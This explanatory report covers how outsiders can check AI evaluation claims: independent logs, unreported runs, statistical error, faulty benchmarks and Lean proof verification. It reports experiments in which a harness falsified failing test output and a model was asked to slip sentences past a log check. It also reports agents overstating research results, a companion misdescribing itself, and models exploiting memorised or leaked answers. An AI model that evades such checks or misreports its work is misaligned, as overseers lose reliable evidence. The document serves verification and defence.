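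In that test, the researchers fixed all the comparison rules before the runs. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of 84 unaltered logs. An earlier test shows why fixing the rules first matters. There the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations, but the number of false alarms depended on the list of exceptions for text that a harness may properly add. The comparison flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs when the researchers used only the exceptions they had named beforehand, and one when they included those they added after reading the logs.

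A second writer records only the events that pass through it. Zhao's gateway would miss an email that the agent sent by another route. In Dai and colleagues' system, the output of an agent's last tool call never goes back to the model, so the outside log doesn't contain it. If the harness rewrites that output, the only independent evidence is the exit code, a number that a program returns to signal success or failure.

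A false statement can also enter both logs. In 14 runs, Dai and colleagues made a harness change the output of failing software tests to a pass before either the model or the harness's own log received it. The outside log of messages to the model then contained the same falsehood. The exit codes still revealed it in all 11 runs that had a failure to hide, because the agent's actions were recorded as well as the messages between the harness and the model.

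A deliberate attacker may find gaps in a check that accidental errors don't expose. The researchers gave an AI model the comparison rules and asked it to add sentences that the check would miss. None of its 65 attempts with new wording succeeded, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the log got past the original check. The researchers corrected a stricter version after the first round, and it caught all 50 attempts in the second, but it also raised a few false alarms.

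Independence is the hardest requirement to meet. The two logs in Zhao's example come from different teams, which protects against a faulty agent or a careless team, but much less against a firm whose management wants to deceive, because both teams work for that firm. Dai and colleagues ran the second log writer themselves, so a sceptic could ask whether they had altered its log. To address this, they retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls from the strictest test, and every copy matched their log exactly.

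That answer isn't available when a company tests its own model on its own computers, because the company making the claim is also the model provider. Someone else would have to keep the second set of records. For instance, the owner of a benchmark can count every attempt a developer makes if it keeps the questions on its own server. An independent evaluator can also run the test and keep the records itself, as ARC Prize did with GPT-6 Astra, but an outsider then has to trust the evaluator.

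Logs written by something other than the software being checked are still rare. Dai and colleagues examined 16 frameworks for building agents and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three keep a log that the software only adds to, but that is the same software being checked. Dai and colleagues have tested their own system only on five harnesses and 14 tasks of at most seven minutes each. Its core was about 230 lines of code plus a short rule for each log format, so trying the idea need not take much work. A second log also reduces privacy, and Zhao advises keeping only the details that the decision rule requires, for a limited time.

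### Unreported runs

The records of an evaluation may be missing whole runs. A developer could run M on the 200 tasks ten times, publish the best run in full and never mention the others. The published transcripts would be authentic and would match an outside checkpoint. The records would be identical if the developer had run the test only once, so by the same-records lemma an outsider can't tell from them which happened.

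Missing tasks are easier to detect than missing runs because outsiders know how many tasks a benchmark has. SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, has 500. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that OpenAI ran only 477 of them when it tested its models o3 and o4-mini, because of "infrastructure challenges". An outsider can calculate how much such a gap could change a score. A model that solved 334 of the 477 would score 70%. On all 500, it would score between 66.8%, if it failed the other 23, and 71.4%, if it solved them all. An outsider can't calculate such a range for missing runs, because a benchmark has no fixed number of runs.

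The size of the effect depends on how much the scores vary between runs. Suppose the runs are independent and their scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points, so that about two-thirds of them fall within 2 points of the mean. On average, the best of five runs will then exceed the true mean by about 1.16 standard deviations, or 2.3 points, and the best of ten by about 1.54 standard deviations, or 3.1 points.

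| Number of runs | Average excess of the best run over the mean | Chance that the best run beats a single run of an equally good model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 50% |
| 2 | 1.1 points | 67% |
| 5 | 2.3 points | 83% |
| 10 | 3.1 points | 91% |
| 20 | 3.7 points | 95% |

If M's true average is 60%, its developer can therefore expect to publish about 63% by choosing the best of ten runs. The last column shows how this affects a comparison with an equally good rival that is run once. If M is run ten times, each of the 11 runs is equally likely to score highest, so M wins ten times out of 11. The first few extra runs raise the expected score the most. Going from one run to five adds 2.3 points, while going from ten to 20 adds only about 0.7.

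A reader can correct for this if the developer reports the number of runs and how much their scores varied. If M's best score in ten runs was 63.1% and the standard deviation was 2 points, the average was probably near 60%. Publishing all ten scores would be better still, because their average would have a standard error of only about 0.6 points.

Some setups really are better than others. The Decoder's article describes an analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, in which changing the harness alone moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points. If a developer tries several harnesses and reports the best score, part of the gain may be real and part may be luck. The developer can separate the two by running the winning setup again, because the real advantage should remain while the luck will on average disappear.

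Agents can make the same mistake when they do research. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which METR asked six AI models to speed up the training of a small language model, with up to $10,000 to spend on each run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but closer checking showed that their gains were random noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, which are so small that a lucky training run can easily be mistaken for one.

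Better agents seem more likely to measure random variation themselves. Prime Intellect, an AI company, set agents a similar task and gave them an estimate of the variation that was slightly too large. The agent measured the variation itself in 62 of about 100 runs, and those runs were concentrated near the top of the results. That doesn't prove that measuring the variation improved the results, since stronger models may both measure it and do well.

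The same selection affects what the public hears about AI. In July 2026, METR observed that reports of AI systems contributing to AI research are biased towards successes, which makes the results hard to generalise. Even if each report is accurate, the overall impression could still be too favourable.

#### Registering runs in advance

A developer can reduce the problem by registering its runs, which means publishing a plan before it has any results. Leading medical journals have required this of clinical trials since 2005. For M, the plan would be a worksheet like the one for GPT-6 Astra. Before the first run, the developer would fill in the number of runs, the decision rule, and the score that will count as the main result, such as the average of all runs.

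The developer then reports every registered run, including the bad ones. If it registers ten and reports nine, readers can see that one is missing. A developer that needs to keep the plan secret can publish a hash commitment to it and reveal the plan with the results.

*Hearsay* shows how registration can constrain researchers. Dai and colleagues used an AI model to judge several properties of the 16 frameworks, and had registered a requirement that people agree with at least 80% of a sample of its judgements. Two people agreed with 26 out of 33, or 79%, which was one too few, so the researchers based no claims on those properties. Without the registered threshold, they could easily have described 79% as good agreement. They also registered 59 predictions for their later experiments and reported that 45 had held, so readers know about the 14 that didn't.

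Registering a plan doesn't reveal earlier, unregistered runs. A developer could privately test M twenty times, find a setup and a set of tasks that suit it, and only then publish a plan. This is another reason for someone besides the developer to keep records, such as a benchmark owner that counts attempts. Newly written tasks also help, because the developer can't have tried M on them beforehand.

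### A system's own account of its work

AI systems increasingly write reports on their own work. Such a report, like the flight-booking agent's closing message, is a claim by the system being tested, even if the harness saved it in the log.

In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) compared an AI companion's descriptions of itself with the records of what its software had done. They had built the companion, Lita, and nine colleagues used it for about a month. Lita was supposed to remember facts about each person, build up a picture of their habits, and develop an account of how it was changing itself. The logs and the code showed that it had never accumulated anything for the picture of habits or the account of its own changes. The software split sentences at the spaces to match new observations with old ones, but the Japanese entries had no spaces.

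The users had no way of seeing this. They rated Lita's memory of past conversations fairly well, and that part did work. Only one of the nine agreed that Lita felt itself changing and growing through its conversations. The rest were right to be unconvinced, since the mechanism behind that claim had never run, but they couldn't have known what was wrong. Nine colleagues and one system are too few to show how often users believe such claims. Builders can also miss the fault, as Ikeda did when using Lita's stored entries to prepare a description of its character four months before the audit found that the mechanism had never worked.

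The same caution applies when agents report on their own research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe early results from InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether agents can invent a new technique for training AI models. For this version, Epoch chose a recent paper the models had never seen. It introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had to find a method that was new to them and improved performance as much, though they didn't have to rediscover that one.

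The agents' best efforts achieved only 15% of the published method's gains, although their experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Reporting the best effort makes this negative result more convincing, because any luck in the selection would have raised the figure. The same choice would have weakened Epoch's case if it had announced that the agents could match human researchers.

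Owen and Bye subtitled their article "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". A checker who receives an agent's report of a successful new method should therefore start with the training logs and count the runs the agent tried. If the agent picked the best of several runs, the checker should train again with the same method and new random numbers, since the luck that helped that run is unlikely to recur.

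## Recomputing and rerunning the result

A checker who has the records and some reason to trust them can test the score in four ways. The table lists them in order of the resources they require, from least to most.

| Check | What it takes | What it can refute | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute the figure from the item scores | A file of scores and a few minutes | The arithmetic, the treatment of crashes, the size of a lead over another model | Wrong grades |
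| Regrade the transcripts | Transcripts, tasks and skilled readers | Individual passes and failures | Conditions that helped or hindered the model without leaving a trace |
| Rerun the same test | The model, harness and tasks, and money for computing | The claim that the system typically gets this score | Faulty questions, or questions the model memorised in training |
| Test with new items | The model, a harness, and people who can write and check new tasks | The claim that the ability extends beyond the original questions | Whether the original run happened as described |

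It makes sense to recompute the result from the item scores before rerunning the test. If model M's item scores add up to 52%, an outsider can tell that the developer's figure of 60% is wrong without paying for a rerun.

A reader can also recompute a score to see how much a technical problem could have mattered. In July 2025 Epoch AI tested xAI's Grok 4 on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard and mostly unpublished mathematics problems. Grok 4 solved one of the 48 problems, a score of 2%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that network errors and timeouts affected eight of the problems, and that Epoch generally counted these as wrong. Without the errors, Grok 4 would have scored at most 19% (nine out of 48).

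Regrading stored answers can correct for a faulty grader, but if the problem itself is faulty, the models have to be rerun. In January 2026 Epoch found faults in two Tier 4 problems. One had a faulty grader, so Epoch regraded the stored answers and corrected the scores. The other was worded incorrectly, so Epoch had to give the corrected problem to every model that had scored above 10%. Only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it.

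Regrading can also apply a stricter standard than the original grading. SWE-bench Verified counts a code change as correct if it passes automatic tests. In March, METR (2026) paid four software maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, to review changes that had passed in Epoch's runs. The maintainers' projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. METR concluded that maintainers would not accept many of the changes. The scores are still correct counts of passed tests, but they are weak evidence that a model does work a maintainer would accept.

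Testing a model on questions its developer hasn't seen can show whether earlier access to the other questions helped it. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, has access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions. Epoch withholds the other 20. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 at least once in two runs. These were five of the 20 withheld problems (25%) and three of the 28 that OpenAI could access (11%). The samples are small, but there is no sign that access raised the score.

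### How far chance can move a score

Any score from a limited number of questions is partly luck. If a model answers a fraction p of n questions correctly, the usual estimate of its standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of M's 60% score on 200 tasks is √(0.6 × 0.4/200), or about 3.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from about 53% to 67%. Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that evaluators treat the questions as a random sample from a much larger set they might have asked. The standard error describes how far the score on this sample is likely to be from the score on the whole set.

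The formula is unreliable when p is close to 0 or 1. If a model answers all 20 questions in a test correctly, p(1 − p) is zero, so the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which is more certainty than 20 questions can justify. With 19 correct answers, the interval runs from about 85% to 105%, even though a score can't exceed 100%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one for small tests. The Wilson interval includes every true success rate that would make the observed score reasonably likely, rather than estimating the error from the score. For a score of n out of n, the lower limit of the 95% interval is n/(n + 3.84), so 20 out of 20 gives an interval from 84% to 100%. A score of 19 out of 20 gives 76% to 99%.

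The problem can persist even when a test has more than a handful of questions. Bowyer and colleagues simulated many tests of models whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and it did so less often on smaller tests.

The formula can also give too small an error when questions are related. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get every question about it wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error for one model rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Such underestimates may be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If that were true of M's test, the real standard error would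 be about 6 to 9 points.

Evaluators can reduce the error by asking each question several times and averaging the results. Miller divides the variance, which is the square of the standard error, into two parts:

SE² = (V_q + V_a/K)/n

V_q measures how much the questions differ in difficulty for the model, V_a measures how much its answers to the same question vary, and K is the number of answers to each question. If the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, V_q is 1/12 and V_a is 1/6. Four answers to each question would then halve the variance compared with one, but thousands would remove only two-thirds of it, because the set of questions stays the same. Treating four answers to each of 200 questions as 800 separate questions would therefore make the result look more precise than it is.

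Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, notes that the relevant error depends on the claim. If M's developer claims an average of 60% on these particular 200 tasks, the only relevant error comes from variation in M's answers. If the developer claims that M can solve 60% of tasks like these, the choice of tasks also contributes to the error. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results can confuse notions of performance like these or fail to measure the uncertainty accurately.

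### Comparing two runs question by question

Suppose a developer reports that its model answered 190 of 198 questions correctly, or 96.0%. An outsider runs the same test and finds 180 correct answers, or 90.9%. Could chance alone explain the 5.1-point gap?

An outsider who has only the two totals has to treat the runs as independent samples. The standard errors are 1.40 and 2.04 points, so the standard error of the difference is √(1.40² + 2.04²), or 2.48 points. Dividing 5.05 by 2.48 gives a z of about 2.04. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time.

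That calculation allows for the possibility that one run had easier questions, although both runs used the same ones. A paired test removes this source of error by comparing the runs question by question. Suppose the item scores look like this:

| | Correct in the outsider's run | Wrong in the outsider's run |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in the developer's run | 176 | 14 |
| Wrong in the developer's run | 4 | 4 |

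Only the 18 questions that the model got right in one run and wrong in the other provide evidence that one run was better. It got 176 of the others right both times and four wrong both times. If the two runs took place under equivalent conditions, each of the 18 was equally likely to favor either run, like a coin toss. The chance that 18 tosses split at least as unevenly as 14 to 4, in either direction, is about 0.031, which is the p-value of the exact paired test.

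The totals alone don't determine that p-value. They show that the developer's run had ten more correct answers, but a difference of ten could come from many combinations:

| Correct only in the developer's run | Correct only in the outsider's run | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.002 |
| 14 | 4 | 0.031 |
| 18 | 8 | 0.076 |

All three rows are consistent with totals of 190 and 180. The first row is strong evidence that something differed between the runs, while the last is fairly weak evidence. To know which row applies, the outsider needs the developer's score for each question. This is why the software in *evalci* (2026) works from a table of items rather than two totals.

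A model can get the same score in two runs without solving the same problems. GPT-5 Pro scored 13% in both of its runs on FrontierMath's Tier 4, one through OpenAI's website and one through Epoch's own harness. It solved six problems in each run, but not the same six.

A p-value of 0.031 means that equivalent runs would produce such an uneven split about 3% of the time, so someone who checked 30 accurate claims this way should expect about one result like it. It doesn't mean there is a 97% chance that the developer's claim is wrong, and it doesn't identify the cause of the split. The outsider may have used a worse harness, or the developer may have published the best of several runs.

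Pairing matters most when evaluators also average many answers to each question. Wang gives the example of two models that each solve about half of the 164 questions in HumanEval, a coding test. If evaluators use one answer per question and ignore the pairing, the gap between the models' scores has to be about 11 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. Pairing alone reduces this to about 8 points, and pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4. A developer that publishes several scores for each question therefore lets outsiders detect much smaller differences.

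### Who reruns the tests

Epoch AI compared developers' published scores with its own on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 questions from the science benchmark GPQA. It chose the best-performing model it had tested from each of eight developers. The models were released between 2023 and 2025. Epoch AI used the developer's own figure for seven of them and, for Mistral's model, a figure from another evaluator that the company had endorsed.

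| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Difference (points) | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
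| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

For each model, Epoch divided the difference by its own standard error and found that the result was small enough to be due to chance. Epoch concluded that most published scores agreed closely with its own and that systematic overestimation appeared to be rare.

This is good evidence against large exaggerations on this test but weaker evidence against small ones, because a difference had to exceed about 4 to 6 points to be significant. Six of the eight published scores were higher than Epoch's, but if each were equally likely to be higher or lower, at least six would be higher about one time in seven. Much of Epoch's standard error probably comes from the choice of questions. Both sides used the same questions, so a paired test could have detected smaller differences if the developers had released their scores on each question. Epoch notes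 that the results may not apply to other benchmarks. GPQA Diamond is multiple-choice and simple to run, so one would expect better agreement on it than on a test of agents.

ARC Prize runs the official test itself. Under its ARC Prize Verified programme, it recognises a score only if the score comes from its own procedure on questions it keeps hidden, so nobody can submit a favourable run from their own computers. One verified score still doesn't fully show what a system can do, because GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores differed widely depending on the harness used to run the model.

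Outsiders have to trust ARC Prize's results, so the foundation recruited a panel of academics to oversee its procedure for hidden tests, audit its methods and help write public guidance on testing. The first members were Todd Gureckis of New York University, Guy Van den Broeck of UCLA, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute and Vishal Misra of Columbia University. The foundation chose the members, but they have their own reputations to protect.

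In the same announcement, ARC Prize said that five AI laboratories had donated money for ARC-AGI-3. The foundation says that donations do not influence testing or scores, and that the donors accepted its standard testing policy. Because the donors compete with each other, the foundation has less reason to favour any one of them than it would if it had a single donor. It could still be reluctant to do something that all its donors disliked. A checker would learn more from a published report by the panel than from the foundation's assurance.

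### When the test is wrong

A rerun repeats any mistakes in the test itself, and audits in 2026 found serious problems in three of the best-known benchmarks.

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks from 12 open-source projects, and the team removed those with serious problems. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a second review of 138 of the remaining tasks, each checked by at least six engineers. The engineers found serious faults in the tests or description for 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

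The most common fault was a test that required details the task didn't mention. In one case, the test looked for a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used another name failed. Other tests checked for extra features. One task described a single mathematical bug, but its tests came from a change that fixed three.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. Faulty tasks are likely to be over-represented among those. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full 500. The real share could be higher, because the audit left out the tasks that o3 solved reliably, where one would expect tests that accept bad work. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5 to 10%, partly by extrapolating from the tasks it had reviewed to others that few systems solved. Its *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark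 "Flawed".

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers in training. Given a short hint about one task, GPT-5.2 reproduced the original programmer's fix exactly, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash recalled the details of others. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of these, it included information about a later version of the software, which helped it guess what the hidden tests required. Rerunning the benchmark would give such a model the same undeserved credit.

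OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken (27.4% of the whole set). In a separate review with five software engineers per task, the count was 249 (34.1%).

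Some of the tests were too strict and others too lax, so a broken task can lower a score or raise it. The engineers judged the main problem to be tests that let incomplete fixes pass in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents put that share at 4.1%. The best reported score on the public tasks was 80.3%, or 587 out of 731. Removing the 200 tasks the agents considered broken leaves 531, so the model with that score must have passed at least 56 of the 200. By the engineers' count, it must have passed at least 105 broken tasks. The Decoder reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

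FrontierMath also contained errors, although expert mathematicians had written and reviewed it. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released a corrected version in June, after a human review. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12.

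An earlier correction shows how such an error can affect a score. One of the public sample problems was worded incorrectly, and several models gave the right answer to the question as written, but not the one Epoch expected.

A checker should therefore read a sample of the questions before paying for a rerun, focusing on tasks that every strong model fails and tasks where a surprising success might have come from memory or a weak test. If some tasks are faulty, the checker should decide which to remove without looking at which model would benefit. Both of the coding benchmarks OpenAI audited are used to compare its models with competitors' models, so its list of broken tasks should be checked as carefully as its scores.

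### Why an honest rerun can differ

An agent's score on a test can vary widely by chance from one run to the next. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 complete runs of the same system on the same 95 tasks from LiveMCPBench, a test of how well models use tools. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with an average of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. With that much variation, two runs would often differ by 8 points or more. Part of the variation came from the grader, another language model, which wrote new marking criteria each time.

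Small choices in the setup add to the difference. In an article on why benchmarking is hard, Epoch AI describes running OpenAI's gpt-oss model on GPQA Diamond with several prompts and randomness settings. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, though with only 198 questions, the spread could have been due to chance. On SWE-bench Verified, switching the harness changed Kimi K2 Thinking's score by up to 15 points. After Epoch changed its own harness and test environment for that benchmark in February 2026, scores rose significantly, and its main graph now leaves out the earlier results.

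Epoch also found model providers that cut answers short, returned empty replies, or refused requests when too many arrived at once. With one provider, the setting for how long gpt-oss should reason never reached the model, so all three levels gave the same performance. An outsider who chose the highest level there could, in good faith, report a low score for a setting the model had never used.

Even the amount of memory on the computer running the agent's programs can change the result. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 six times with different limits on computing resources, keeping the Claude model, harness and tasks the same. Infrastructure errors caused 5.8% of tasks to fail under the strictest limits and 0.5% with no limits. The overall score was 6 points higher with no limits than under the strictest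 ones.

The cause of that gain changed as the limits rose. Up to about three times the recommended resources, crashes fell but the score did not clearly improve, since most of the affected attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the model succeeded with methods that had been impossible under tighter limits, such as installing large software packages. The strict and generous versions therefore tested somewhat different abilities. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points on such benchmarks unless the setups are documented and match.

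Many papers don't document their evaluations well enough for an outsider to rerun them. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) covers eight well-known papers that introduced agent benchmarks. None identified its software environment fully enough for someone else to restore it exactly. None gave the cost of running the models either, so an outsider can't tell from the paper whether they can afford a rerun.

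Cost also limits how conclusive a rerun can be. Evaluators usually average 8 to 32 runs of a benchmark such as GPQA Diamond, but to save money Epoch used four in its comparison of providers. For open-ended tasks, success can depend on how much is spent, so the amount is part of the claim. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems that AI systems must settle within a fixed budget. A developer that spent a hundred times as much as an outsider on one problem could solve it when the outsider did not, and both results would be correct.

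When a rerun gives a different score, the outsider should first try to match the developer's setup, then change one thing at a time. For example, if switching to the developer's harness brings the score back to the developer's figure, the original claim was probably accurate but depended on that harness.

### When the model has changed or gone

Developers keep updating their models, sometimes without announcing what changed, so some let customers request a dated version and promise to keep it stable. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, note that OpenAI makes this promise, but that nobody has clearly shown how well the company keeps it.

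One attempt to repeat published research shows how seldom a rerun confirms the original results. The researchers started with 85 papers from two software engineering conferences in 2024. Eighteen used OpenAI models and seemed to come with the necessary code and data, but only five of those were complete enough to run. The researchers ran each of the five several times and compared the original figures with the range of new results. They could not fully reproduce any of them, and only two of the five seemed partly reproducible. The models may have changed since, or the published materials may have left something out.

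The developer may eventually withdraw the model. Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, examine 22 models retired by three providers. The median time from release to retirement was 16.45 months, and 17 lasted less than two years. These models are a sample and may not be representative. A retired model can remain available elsewhere for a while. Anthropic withdrew Claude Sonnet 3.7 from its own services in February 2026, but Google planned to keep it longer on its cloud service. If a developer releases a model's parameters, anyone with enough storage can keep a copy.

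The law doesn't necessarily ensure that an outsider can rerun a result. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep certain documents for ten years and automatic logs for at least six months. Ku and Siddiqui point out that neither rule requires the model itself to remain usable.

When a model has been retired, testing its replacement doesn't settle a claim about the original. The hosting company Groq recommended GPT-OSS 120B as one of the replacements when it retired Llama 3.3 70B. Siddiqui had asked both models, among others, to approve or decline the same 50 cases, and they disagreed on 19 (38%, with a 95% interval of 26 to 52%). Their settings also differed, which may explain some of the disagreements, but anyone who assumed the replacement would behave like the original would often have been wrong.

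Ku calculated that figure from Siddiqui's stored answers, without running either model again. Ku also checked the files against their published hashes, reproduced the original results and found a mistake in an earlier draft. The draft had said that in 24 combinations of model and case, the model changed its explanation between repeated runs but never its decision. In the records, this was true of only 22. Ku and Siddiqui are co-authors, so this wasn't an independent check, but anyone with the files could repeat it.

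Preserved records can therefore remain useful for many purposes after the model is gone. An outsider can use them to correct the arithmetic, regrade an answer, remove a faulty question, compare two old runs or confirm that a system once did something. The records can't show how the model would have answered a question that nobody asked it. If M's developer retired it, an outsider could still determine from the 200 transcripts whether it solved 120 of those tasks in that run, but nobody could test whether it would have solved 60% of 200 new ones.

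## Mathematical proofs that a computer can check

If a mathematical proof is complete and written in a language that a computer can read, outsiders can check whether each step follows from the last without the model that produced it or help from the model's developer. A formalisation is a mathematical statement and proof in such a language. The cases below use Lean, a programming language and proof checker that Leonardo de Moura created in 2013 while he worked at Microsoft, and Mathlib, its main shared library of mathematics.

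Mathematicians wanted this kind of check long before AI models wrote proofs. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*, twelve referees reviewed the proof for four years and could say only that they were 99% sure it was correct. In January 2003 Hales began a project to check the proof by computer, which he finished in August 2014. In November 2026, members of the Lean and Mathlib communities checked a much longer proof, of the Riemann hypothesis, in about a day.

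### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, a statement is a kind of object called a type, and a proof of the statement is anything that belongs to that type. For example, a proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Checking a proof means checking that it belongs to the statement's type, which a fairly small program can do.

That program is called the kernel. A larger program, the elaborator, first translates what a person or a model has written, including any shortcuts, into the minimal language that the kernel reads. If the elaborator makes a mistake, the kernel should reject the result, so the check depends mostly on the kernel being correct.

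Even when Lean accepts a file, the file may not prove what its author claims. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* lists what else to check. The code should come as a project that records the exact versions of Lean and Mathlib, because both change constantly. The project should build without errors, and the build should include the file that contains the main theorem. The proof should also use no axioms, or unproved assumptions, beyond Lean's standard three:

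- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal
- `Classical.choice`: from any collection known to be non-empty, one may pick a member
- `Quot.sound`: if one groups objects that count as equivalent, equivalent objects give the same group

Anyone can use the command `#print axioms` to list the axioms that a Lean theorem depends on. This exposes a common gap, because Lean lets authors write `sorry` in place of a missing proof. If a theorem depends on a `sorry`, the list includes an extra axiom, `sorryAx`.

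The hardest thing to check is whether the theorem means what the author claims. An author can define a name for the statement 2 + 2 = 5, and Lean will accept the definition, because naming a statement doesn't prove it. An author can also give the name `TheRiemannHypothesis` to a different statement, or change the meaning of the ordinary numbers so that a trivial theorem looks like a famous one.

On 12 November 2026, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London wrote on his blog that these checks come down to four questions: whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. He published them eight days before the Riemann proof appeared, so nobody could say that its supporters chose the criteria to suit it.

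### The Riemann hypothesis, check by check

The Riemann zeta function, ζ(s), is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … when the real part of s is greater than 1. Mathematicians extend it to every other complex number except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that every other zero has a real part of 1/2. If he was right, the count of prime numbers up to any given number stays close to its expected value.

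Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he believed he had found a proof with Claude. He posted a four-page note and a Lean library but no mathematical paper. According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), the library had 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement that declared "full confidence" in the proof and said it met all four of Buzzard's criteria. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints the statement in full.

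Mathlib already contained the statement, so neither Alpöge nor Claude had to write it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had reported it as part of a project to formalise the theory of the zeta function. In ordinary notation, it says that for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The condition s ≠ 1 excludes an artificial value. ζ has no value at 1, but Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it one. People who know both Lean and number theory have to read the statement to check details like this. If the statement had covered only numbers with a real part greater than 1, where ζ is never zero, Lean would have accepted a short proof of a worthless theorem.

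The checkers also had to confirm that Alpöge's library proved this statement and not a similar-looking one. They stated the hypothesis in a separate file that imported only Mathlib, so nothing in his library could change the meaning of its symbols. Two independent tools showed that this version matched his theorem. Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician who published a log of his checks, also tested whether the result could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis.

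The library has five main theorems, including versions of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are close relatives of ζ. News reports often called this a proof of the "generalised Riemann hypothesis". That is accurate if the name refers only to Dirichlet L-functions, but menow.fr points out that the theorems don't cover every family of L-functions. Even when a computer has verified a theorem, a headline can describe it too broadly.

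Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the five theorems depend only on the three standard axioms. He also scanned all the source files for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption. He used Anthropic's Claude Code for this work, but he published the scripts and a dated log so others can repeat the checks.

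Dozens of people compiled the library and got the same export, a file containing the finished proof in the kernel's minimal language. Enter.co reports that one rebuild, on a machine with no network connection, matched it byte for byte across more than 61.5 billion bytes. The match shows that the export comes from the published code and doesn't depend on anything downloaded during the build.

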